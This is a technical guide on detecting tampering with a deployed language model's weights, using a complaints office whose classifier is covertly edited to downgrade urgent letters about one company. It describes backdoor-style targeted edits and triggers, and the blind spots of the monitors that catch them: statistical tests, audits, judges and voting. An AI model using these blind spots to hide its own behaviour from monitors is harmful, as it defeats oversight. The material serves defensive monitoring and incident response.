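The easiest check is a daily count of each label. If each of the 10,000 letters independently has a 4% chance of the label "urgent", the average count is 400 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. The edit lowers the expected count to 360, which is two standard deviations below the original average. Chance alone produces a count that low on about 2% of days, so staff could easily dismiss the drop.

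The choice of reference period also matters. A common test for comparing counts is the chi-squared test, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, applied to classifiers' labels:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of letters with a given label in a given period, and E is the number expected if both periods had the same proportions. Comparing the 360 with a single ordinary day, whose count also varies by chance, gives X² = 2.2 and a p-value of 0.14. Comparing it with 30 ordinary days gives X² = 4.0 and a p-value of 0.04.

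The fall is clearer over several days, because the missing labels add up faster than chance variation does. Real post varies more than the simple calculation allows, so the last column of the table assumes that the true number of urgent letters also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 50.

| Days added up | Missing "urgent" labels | Size of the fall, chance variation only | Size of the fall, with varying post |
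|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 5 | 200 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 800 | 9.1 | 3.3 |

Even the last column is optimistic, because it treats each day's variation as independent, while some changes in incoming mail persist. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) relays a report that complaints to UK councils, once about two pages long, are now typically about ten times that length because people write them with chatbots. According to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, some organisations are considering word limits or standard forms in response. A new word limit or form could shift the share of urgent labels overnight without any tampering.

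Statistical methods for interpreting label counts can make matters worse. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, devised a way to estimate how many documents of each kind arrived from the labels a classifier gave them. With two labels, their equation becomes:

share labelled "urgent" = a × q + b × (1 − q)

Here q is the true share of urgent letters, a is the share of urgent letters that the model labels correctly, and b is the share of routine letters that it labels "urgent". The office measures a and b on letters with known labels and solves for q.

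Suppose the office's model is 97% accurate, as in the earlier example, and its 300 daily errors are split evenly between urgent complaints it misses and other complaints it labels "urgent". Then a is 250/400, or 0.625, and b is 150/9,600, or about 0.016. On an ordinary day, 4% of labels are "urgent" and the equation gives q = 4%. After the edit, 3.6% of labels are "urgent" and the equation gives q = 3.3%. The office would conclude that only 334 urgent complaints had arrived, although the true number was still 400.

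The method goes wrong because it assumes the classifier has not changed. Lipton and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a model's rate of pneumonia diagnoses jumps from 0.1% to 5%. They attribute the jump to the patients because the model "remains fixed". An office that suspects tampering can't assume this until it has checked the weights.

Recording the model's probabilities as well as its labels helps to detect broad changes. In tests on two image collections, Rabanser and colleagues detected 79% of simulated shifts from the probabilities of 10,000 images, compared with 57% from the labels alone. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, they detected it from the probabilities 66% of the time. The edit affects a much smaller share, 0.4% of letters. Rabanser and colleagues also changed the images rather than the model, and they do not present their methods as a defence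 against attackers.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which they used on probabilities, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Moving 40 of 10,000 letters from a high probability to a low one opens a gap of at most 0.4 percentage points. With that many letters and a long reference period, a gap has to reach about 1.4 points to be significant at the 5% level, so the office would need about 12 days of letters to detect the change.

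Counting labels by subject works much better. Ordinary search software can find company names in the letters, and the office can count the urgent labels for each company. For the affected company, the count falls from 40 to zero, a drop of more than six standard deviations. A company with only four urgent letters a day would have none on about 2% of days by chance, but the probability of three such days in a row is about 6 in a million. The search has to run separately from the model, because altered weights could also affect which names the model extracts. The office should make similar counts by length, language and type of complaint, because an edit might not depend on a company's name.

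### Auditing letters by hand

An audit compares labels with the judgement of people who have read the letters. If staff read 200 random letters a day, they have a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of including an affected one. At three minutes a letter, this takes ten hours of work a day. If the model mislabels 3% of letters and the readers misjudge another 2%, they will disagree with the model about ten times a day even without the edit, which adds an average of 0.8 disagreements.

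Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. They measure what the software missed with an elusion test, which samples the discarded documents to estimate the share that are relevant. This share is called elusion. For the office, the letters labelled "routine" correspond to the discarded documents.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that judgements about selected documents alone cannot put a useful limit on the number missed. Their proof compares two collections that have identical selected documents, but in one collection none of the discarded documents are relevant and in the other all of them are. An auditor who reads only the selected documents cannot tell which collection they came from. The complaints office could therefore check all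 360 letters labelled "urgent" and learn nothing about the missing 40.

They also prove that ruling out m misses among N discarded documents requires reading a number of them roughly proportional to N/m, provided the audit finds no misses. At 95% confidence, that number is about 3N/m, a form of the "rule of three". To rule out 40 misses among 9,640 routine letters, the office would have to read about 720 and find no urgent ones.

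However, the office's model already misses 150 urgent letters a day, so a sample of routine letters will almost always include some of them. The edit raises the number missed to 190 a day and elusion from 1.6% to 2.0%. At 200 routine letters a day, staff would need more than two weeks to read the roughly 3,700 required for that difference to reach two standard errors. Sampling only the routine pile barely raises the chance of including an affected letter, from 55% to 56%, because the pile contains almost all the post.

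Low elusion can also be misleading. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. An elusion rate of 5% means that the review missed 45,000 relevant documents, so its recall, the share of relevant documents it found, was only 55%. In the office, the edit lowers recall from 62.5% to 52.5%, a much larger change than in elusion.

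Recall is hard to estimate precisely, though. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test of a generative AI tool from Relativity, the legal software company where three of the previous article's five authors work. An expert read 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant ones. The tool had found 87.7% of these, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.9% to 94.2%, so a ten-point fall in recall could easily go unnoticed.

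A large sample may not solve this. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. At an elusion rate of 1.6%, the margin would narrow to about half a point, but that is still larger than the edit's effect. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of implying that such samples estimate recall just as precisely.

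### Making an audit more sensitive

The office can find affected letters with less reading if it chooses more carefully which letters to check. Suppose a search for words such as "injury" and "eviction" picks out 1,000 routine letters, including 30 of the affected 40. A random 100 of these would include at least one affected letter 96% of the time, with half the reading of the original audit. A small random sample of all the post is still worth keeping, because the search might use the wrong words.

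Looking for patterns among the errors also helps. In a week, readers checking 200 random letters a day would find about 70 ordinary disagreements and five or six caused by the edit, all in letters naming the affected company. If 1% of letters name that company, it would normally appear in fewer than one disagreement a week, and it would appear in six or more by chance about once in 11,000 weeks. If the office monitored 100 such companies, the chance that any of them reached six in a given week would still be just under 1%.

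This calculation assumes that ordinary errors are spread evenly, which is sometimes true. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports 14 errors in 1,454 classifications, spread across ten decades of text with no clustering in time. But *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document images, found frequent errors that recurred in the same direction because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A cluster is therefore a reason to read more letters about the company, and the office should compare the cluster with those from before the suspected change.

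People make errors too. In the legal test that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior reviewers had accepted. In an earlier study, when one expert judged the same documents twice, the documents marked relevant both times were only 60% to 81% of those marked at least once. An audit of urgency will also contain doubtful cases, though urgency may be easier to judge than relevance to a lawsuit.

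Agreement can be much higher when the rules are clear. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen titles and abstracts. An engineer who could not see the model's decisions screened 322 of the same records, and the two agreed on 91.4%. The model had excluded two of the 53 records the engineer included (3.8%). With so few records, the true rate of wrong exclusions could plausibly be as low as 0.5% or as high as 13%.

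Readers in an audit should likewise not see the model's label at first, because it might influence them. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that recall estimates are valid only when the judgements are independent of the process being tested. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which readers see the model's label, reconsider any disagreements and record each change of mind.

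*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a way to sort the remaining disagreements. The reviewer first checks the written labelling rules. If the rules clearly support the reader's label, the model was wrong. If they clearly support the model's label, the reader was wrong. Otherwise, the rules may need rewriting. Only clear model errors should count as possible signs of tampering.

### Known-answer documents

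The office might write a known-answer document, such as a letter about a heater that burned a child, and decide in advance that its correct label is "urgent". A single wrong label can then be strong evidence of a fault. As with other fixed prompts, though, the test can reveal the fault only if the letter contains whatever activates it.

The answer is to vary the letters systematically.

| What to vary | Examples | What it might reveal |
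|---|---|---|
| Names | Full names, abbreviations, subsidiaries, misspellings | An edit about one company or person |
| Subject | Injury, eviction, missing refund | An edit limited to one kind of complaint |
| Length | 50, 500, 800 and 5,000 tokens | A backdoor activated by length |
| Language | English, Polish, slang, poor spelling | A change that affects one group of writers |
| Layout | Email, scanned letter, bullet points, unusual symbols | A trigger in the formatting |

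Suppose complaints name 500 companies. The office could send a test letter about every company each day, using about six seconds of GPU time, because an average letter takes 12 milliseconds to process. Staff can write 20 basic letters and have software insert the names. If the office instead tested 50 different companies a day, chosen at random, it would have a 10% chance of including the affected one on any day and a 52% chance in a week. Working through a list in order, 50 a day, would guarantee a test of every company within ten days.

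Some edits depend on two features, such as a company's name and an injury. With 500 names, 10 subjects, 4 lengths and 5 languages, there are 100,000 combinations. Testing every pair of features takes far fewer letters, because each letter covers several pairs. There are 5,000 pairs of names and subjects, and about 5,000 carefully chosen letters can cover these and all the other pairs. At average length, these letters would take a minute to process. The set could still miss a trigger that nobody thought to include, such as the section sign in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

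Letters that differ only in the company's name are especially useful. If the model labels a letter "urgent" when it names a competitor and "routine" when it names the affected company, the letter's difficulty can't explain the difference. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a similar design, which tests relevant documents alongside generated variants and puts a limit on how often either escapes detection. The limit applies only to the kinds of variation chosen in advance.

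Before using a new test letter, the office should run it through the approved model and keep it only if the model gives the right label by a wide margin. Otherwise an existing weakness could look like tampering. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a tool that sorts responses to UK government consultations by theme. A report on the tool found it systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, and noted that language models may perform worse on poor English or slang. The office should still keep some such letters that the approved model labels wrongly, but judge them by whether the error rate changes.

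The test letters should enter the pipeline by the same route as real ones, with nothing in the text to identify them. The gateway can keep a private list of the test letters and remove their labels before those labels reach the queues or the daily counts. A fixed set becomes less useful over time because an intruder could learn it from the logs. The office can replace part of the set each week and keep the rest to compare results over time.

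### Comparing labels with a second model

A second, independent model can label every letter without waiting for a person. Unlike replay on a trusted copy, this can also reveal faults the approved model already had, but two sound models often disagree.

If both models are 97% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, of letters, which is 582 a day. If they make half their errors on the same letters, they disagree on only 300. The office should count the letters that the first model labels "routine" and the second labels "urgent", because the edit produces only this kind of disagreement. Suppose there are normally 150 of these a day, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the second model labels all 40 affected letters correctly, the count rises to 190, more than three standard deviations above normal. Sorting those 190 letters by company would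 show about 40 from the affected one, so staff could see the problem without reading them all.

Some faults are harder to find when two models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

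These figures do not apply directly to the office, where there are only two labels, so two wrong models always agree. The relevant measure there is how often both models misjudge the same letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that, in a small set of 46 difficult questions, all four models answered the same six wrongly. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

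For detecting tampering, though, shared errors are partly an advantage, because they reduce ordinary disagreements between the models, while an edit to one model doesn't alter the other. The second model should have its own weights, not an adapter on the same base, and should run on a separate server. It should not be trained on the office's recent labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* warns that a model trained on systematically wrong labels learns the errors with high confidence. A classifier trained on letters labeled after the edit would learn to label complaints about the company as routine, as the altered model does.

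According to Computer Weekly, the consultation tool already uses several language models to classify each response and accepts a theme only if most of them agree. With three models, one altered model would be outvoted whenever the other two were right. Voting would then keep the labels correct but conceal the tampering, unless the operator recorded which model's label differed.

Voting is less helpful against ordinary errors. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but right answers were often outvoted.

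### Checking extracted facts

Many pipelines also extract facts from documents. The complaints office might have its model record the company, the date and the amount claimed in each letter. Unlike a label, these facts should appear in the letter itself, so ordinary software can check them:

1. Convert names, dates and amounts to a standard form, so that "£1,240.00" matches "£1,240".
2. Search the letter for each extracted value.
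3. Require an exact match for quotations, apart from spacing and punctuation marks.
4. Send anything missing from the letter to a person.

Checking that each recorded value appears in the letter should catch the error if the amount claimed is £1,240 and the model records £240. It won't catch a real value in the wrong field. If the letter also mentions an earlier refund of £240, the model could record that as the amount claimed and still pass. The office can make this kind of error less likely to pass by asking the model for the sentence that supports each value, then checking that the sentence is in the letter and contains the value. Staff would still have to judge whether the sentence supports the value.

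A second model can check the meaning of each field. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) tested a grading model that reads the document and the first model's answers, scores each field and suggests corrections. The grader's values matched the correct ones 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model. On difficult cases, the figures were 76.6% and 61.1%. The paper suggests that checking an existing answer is easier than finding one. But the grader was still wrong about a fifth of the time, so its corrections should not automatically replace the originals.

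### Checking summaries

Summaries need the same checks of figures, names and quotations, but a summary can pass them all and still mislead by leaving out a fact such as the child's burns. Omissions are normal in a summary, so the office has to look for unusual ones. For example, it could count how often summaries of letters that mention an injury also mention it. If 90% normally do, and omissions are independent, the chance that the summaries of ten such letters about one company would all omit the injury is one in ten billion.

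For claims that no text search can verify, operators often use another language model as a judge. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a common method, in which the judge splits a text into separate claims and decides whether the source supports each one:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

A summary with nine supported claims and one false one scores 0.9, even if the false claim is that nobody was hurt. A summary that omits the injury can score 1. The office should therefore also ask the judge to list important facts in the letter that the summary leaves out.

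Judges make many mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate on up to 28.6%. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of correct sentences, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in 41% of flawless five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁵).

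Different judges can also give very different results. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had two models check the same 1,000 summaries for hallucinations (invented or unsupported content). GPT-5.2 found them in none, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. In a sample of cases where the judges agreed, human annotators confirmed their verdict 93% of the time. The office can therefore focus its reading on cases where the judges disagree, as *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) does with cases where a model's verdict conflicts with a benchmark's label.

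How the office presents a summary can also change the judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes in formatting and paraphrasing could affect the verdicts of every judge it tested, so the office should keep the judge's instructions and format fixed. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models had the most difficulty with errors in the middle of financial documents, so giving the judge long letters one section at a time may help.

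An unreliable judge can still detect tampering if its error rate stays roughly constant. Suppose the office summarises every letter, and an edit puts one false sentence into each of the 40 summaries about the company. Before the edit, a judge with a 10% error rate flags about 4,100 of the day's 10,000 summaries. The edit adds about 21 flags, less than half a standard deviation. Among the 40 summaries about the company, however, the number flagged rises from about 16 to 37, almost seven standard deviations. The judge has to run on separate weights, because a fault in the altered endpoint could otherwise affect both the summary and the verdict.

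## Telling tampering from updates, faults and new kinds of documents

A monitor can detect that an endpoint's answers have changed, but not why. Weight tampering, an authorised update, a failed machine or a new system prompt could all set off the same alarm. To judge which is most likely, an operator needs to know how often harmless changes happen. Researchers have run monitors on commercial endpoints for long enough to estimate this roughly.

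### What monitors have found on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months in 2025, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose endpoints were monitored for 6.9 endpoint-years.

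Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The provider chooses the software, hardware and numerical precision, so an endpoint's behavior can change even though the published weights don't. The figure is also partly due to the sample, since at least three-quarters of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models.

Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. On another endpoint, run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means somebody had made a superficial change to the tokenizer.

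B3IT, the method based on tied tokens, found changes more often. Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. With only eight changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to five. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many weights. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check whether their uses still work.

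The most clearly explained alarm came from Stability Monitor, which flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, in December 2025. According to Leshin and colleagues, Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, the researchers had compared several providers of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, but almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm, which made the alarms there useless for finding tampering.

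Nobody has shown that any of these changes was tampering. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports similar anomalies as statistical deviations rather than accusations of fraud, because updated weights, approved quantisation and caching can all cause them.

Unauthorised changes do happen, though. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok answered users of the social network X under a modified system prompt, a change that a hash of the model's weights would not have detected. Two of the incidents were publicly blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

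The choice of test also affects how many endpoints look suspicious. *AgentProv* (2026) applied three tests to the same nine endpoints. Its own test, which examines the software tools a model chooses to use, accepted seven as genuine. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. The stricter tests may have been reacting to hidden prompts or different templates, but this is a guess, because nobody outside the providers knows how the endpoints were configured.

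### What providers disclose

A customer who gets an alarm could check the provider's documentation for an explanation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined what seven model developers and six hosting providers publish. The auditors looked for a chain of custody, a documented link between the model in a published safety evaluation and the model that customers reach. The full standard requires a named version of the evaluated model, a version identifier in the endpoint's replies, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 providers met it.

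The auditors also tested some endpoints and found that behaviour could vary with the host, the language of the request and the date. They could not determine what caused these differences, because no public information linked the served system to a specific evaluated model.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar result with nine model developers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one tested. A model's name may also stay the same through many updates. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months, though it recorded them in its release notes.

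Replicate, a hosting company, offers better identification. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but they can tell when the name changes. Customers should also read the terms of service before they start monitoring, since six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have clauses on competing products that might cover it.

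Version names and configuration codes are weaker evidence than they seem, and a new code is a poor reason to suspect tampering. OpenAI has supplied some replies with a code that identifies the server configuration behind them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeating one request with fixed settings. Each of the four dated model versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Yet log probability tracking had found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints the year before. The periods differ, but the most likely explanation is that most configuration differences barely affect the answers.

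One version name can also cover different behaviour. *The name is not the model* tested a Gemini model with 100 harmful requests through two routes offered by OpenRouter. Both routes reported the same dated version, but the model complied with about 27% of the requests on one and a few percent on the other. The difference may lie in a prompt, a filter or the routing, so a hash of the weights is not enough to identify a service. The test covered one model and one gateway, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

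### How likely an alarm is to mean tampering

Bayes' theorem combines these rates into a probability. If alarms are rare enough that two causes seldom coincide, it reduces to:

P(tampering | alarm) = t × d / (t × d + h)

Here t is the average number of times a year that somebody tampers with an endpoint, d is the share of those cases that the monitor detects, and h is the number of alarms a year from harmless causes.

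For h, the field results suggest 0.86, if all 37 suspected changes were harmless. There is no comparable estimate of t. Even if investigators had traced all 37 changes to harmless causes, tampering could still account for up to about 8% of such alarms at 95% confidence. The calculation therefore has to assume a value. Suppose tampering affects one endpoint in 1,000 each year and the monitor detects half of it. Then:

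P(tampering | alarm) = 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.86) ≈ 0.06%

That is about one alarm in 1,700. A customer who accused the provider of tampering after every alarm would almost always be wrong.

The complaints office is in a better position because it runs its own model and can log every change. Suppose its endpoint has as many harmless changes as a commercial one, but the office can match 99% of the resulting alarms to logged changes. Unexplained harmless alarms then occur 0.0086 times a year, and the probability that an unexplained alarm means tampering rises to 5.5%. This is far from proof, but it easily justifies spending a few minutes hashing the weights in GPU memory.

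A memory hash that differs from the reference raises the probability of tampering again. Suppose the hash differs in 90% of the tampering cases that set off the monitor, but in only 1% of unexplained harmless alarms, such as those from an accidental bit flip. The mismatch then multiplies the odds of tampering by 90, which raises the probability from 5.5% to 84%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed rates of tampering.

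| Endpoints tampered with each year | Alarm on a commercial endpoint | Unexplained alarm with a complete log | Unexplained alarm and wrong memory hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 5.5% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 98% |

The absolute figures depend heavily on the assumed rate, but in every row a complete log makes an alarm at least 60 times as informative. Chauvin and colleagues' 0.86 comes from a cautious alarm rule. A more sensitive monitor with a lower threshold would also react to smaller harmless changes, so it would need an even better log.

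The draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends using version control to record any change to hardware, software, configuration values or training data. The office's log should also cover system prompts, adapters, restarts and drivers. It should be on a separate machine, so that an intruder on the server can't add an entry to explain an edit to the weights.

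An alarm that coincides with a logged update is still worth checking, because an intruder might wait for an update to disguise the tampering. The office can apply the same update to its trusted copy and see whether the copy's answers to the test prompts change in the same way. If they don't change, the update doesn't explain the alarm.

### Combining the checks

New kinds of documents are the easiest innocent cause to rule out, because they don't change the model's answers to old documents. Suppose the daily count of "urgent" labels falls from 400 to 360. The office can take 10,000 letters from a day when the server was known to be sound, rerun them on the production server and compare the labels, which takes about two minutes of GPU time. If only a few borderline labels differ, the incoming letters have probably changed. If 40 old complaints about one company switch from "urgent" to "routine",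 a change in the incoming letters can't be the cause.

The table gives the likeliest cause of each pattern on a self-hosted system.

| File hashes | Memory hash | Replay | Test prompts | Label counts | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differs | Differs | May change | May shift | Altered file, or an update missing from the log |
| Match | Differs | Large gaps on one subject | Often unchanged | Shift for that subject | Targeted edit during loading or in GPU memory |
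| Match | Differs | Matches, or gaps on many subjects | May change | Usually steady | Flipped bit |
| Match | Matches | Large gaps on one subject | Often unchanged | Shift for that subject | Unapproved adapter, or a falsified memory hash |
| Match | Matches | Small gaps on many subjects | May change | Usually steady | New hardware or serving software |
| Match | Matches | Matches | Change | May shift | Changed system prompt |
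| Match | Matches | Matches | Unchanged | Shift | New kinds of documents |
| Match | Matches | Matches | Unchanged | Steady, but audits find errors | Fault in the approved model |

A changed system prompt passes replay because both machines process its tokens. The office can find the change by comparing the recorded prompt with the approved one.

If the intruder edited the office's model in GPU memory, the results would fit the second row. The file hashes would match, but the memory hash wouldn't. Replay would give "urgent" for 40 letters that the server labelled "routine", all about one company, and that company's count of urgent letters would fall to zero. General test prompts might not reveal the edit.

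The office can then confirm the cause by subtracting the approved weights from a saved copy of the altered ones. If one weight differs by a single bit, the GPU's error counts may help to show whether the flip was accidental. If a whole matrix differs and the difference has rank 1, an edit like ROME is much more likely than a hardware fault.

An operator with several replicas, which are identical copies of the service on different machines, should compare them too. Wrong labels from only one replica suggest a problem in that machine's memory or hardware. If all the replicas give the same wrong labels, the operator should look first at what they share, such as the weight file, a software library or the system prompt.

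A customer of a commercial endpoint usually has only test prompts and label counts, so they can't use the table to tell most of the causes apart. If the model is open-weight, the customer can also replay requests on a trusted copy, though unknown hardware and hidden prompts will make the comparison less precise.

### Responding to a suspected change

Restarting the server after a wrong memory hash would destroy the evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls for forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containment. The office should therefore turn off automatic restarts and save the weights from GPU memory. Saving them takes 8 seconds, during which about one letter arrives. The office should also save the loaded adapters, the system prompt, the list of running software and the GPU's error records, then hash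 all these files so it can later show that nobody has altered them.

Logs need the same protection, and some may not exist. Microsoft warns that privacy measures such as minimal logging and short retention limit what investigators can learn after an incident, so an organisation has to decide in advance how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping raw outputs as well as prompts and settings, because the model may not give the same answer again.

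Next, the office stops sending traffic to the replica but leaves the program running. In Kubernetes, a failed readiness check has this effect. Someone needs the authority to do this at short notice. In the coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and engineers carry out the work. Until the service returns, the office can sort letters with another verified copy of the model or by hand.

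The office then restores the service from a file that matches the signed manifest, preferably on a different machine. If a malicious library or compromised firmware altered the weights, it could alter a clean file on the old machine within minutes. After loading the file, the office should check the memory hash and rerun the letters that the altered model got wrong. The coalition also advises trying to reproduce the attack, restoring service in stages and monitoring it more closely for a while.

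To date the change, the office needs to find the last check that could have detected it. A matching memory hash qualifies if the hashing program was trustworthy. A passed health check does not qualify, and neither do test prompts that never mention the company. Replaying 1% of a day's letters is not enough either, because it has a 67% chance of missing all 40 affected letters.

Suppose the hourly memory check stopped working and the last match was seven days ago. The office has received 70,000 letters since then, which the trusted copy can process in 14 minutes at full speed. By going through them in order of arrival, the office can find the first mislabeled letter about the company, which gives the latest possible time for the edit. Affected letters arrive every 36 minutes on average, so there is about a 96% chance that the first one came within two hours of the edit. Investigators can compare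 that time with records of logins, software installations and GPU resets.

The same run gives every letter a new label. The office should reprocess every letter handled since the last good check, even if the first wrong label came days later, because the intruder may have made other changes that nobody has noticed. If the edit was in place for the whole week, about 280 letters change from "routine" to "urgent". Staff need 14 hours to read them at three minutes each, and should start with those that mention an immediate danger. Some of the new labels will still be wrong, because the approved model misses about 150 urgent letters a day.

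After correcting the labels, the office still has to reset deadlines, correct any monthly report that counted the letters, and remove the wrong labels from data meant for training its next model. It may also have to explain the delay to people who waited too long for help. The office cannot do any of this for letters it has already deleted, so it should keep each letter at least until a later check has confirmed that the weights were sound when the model labelled it.
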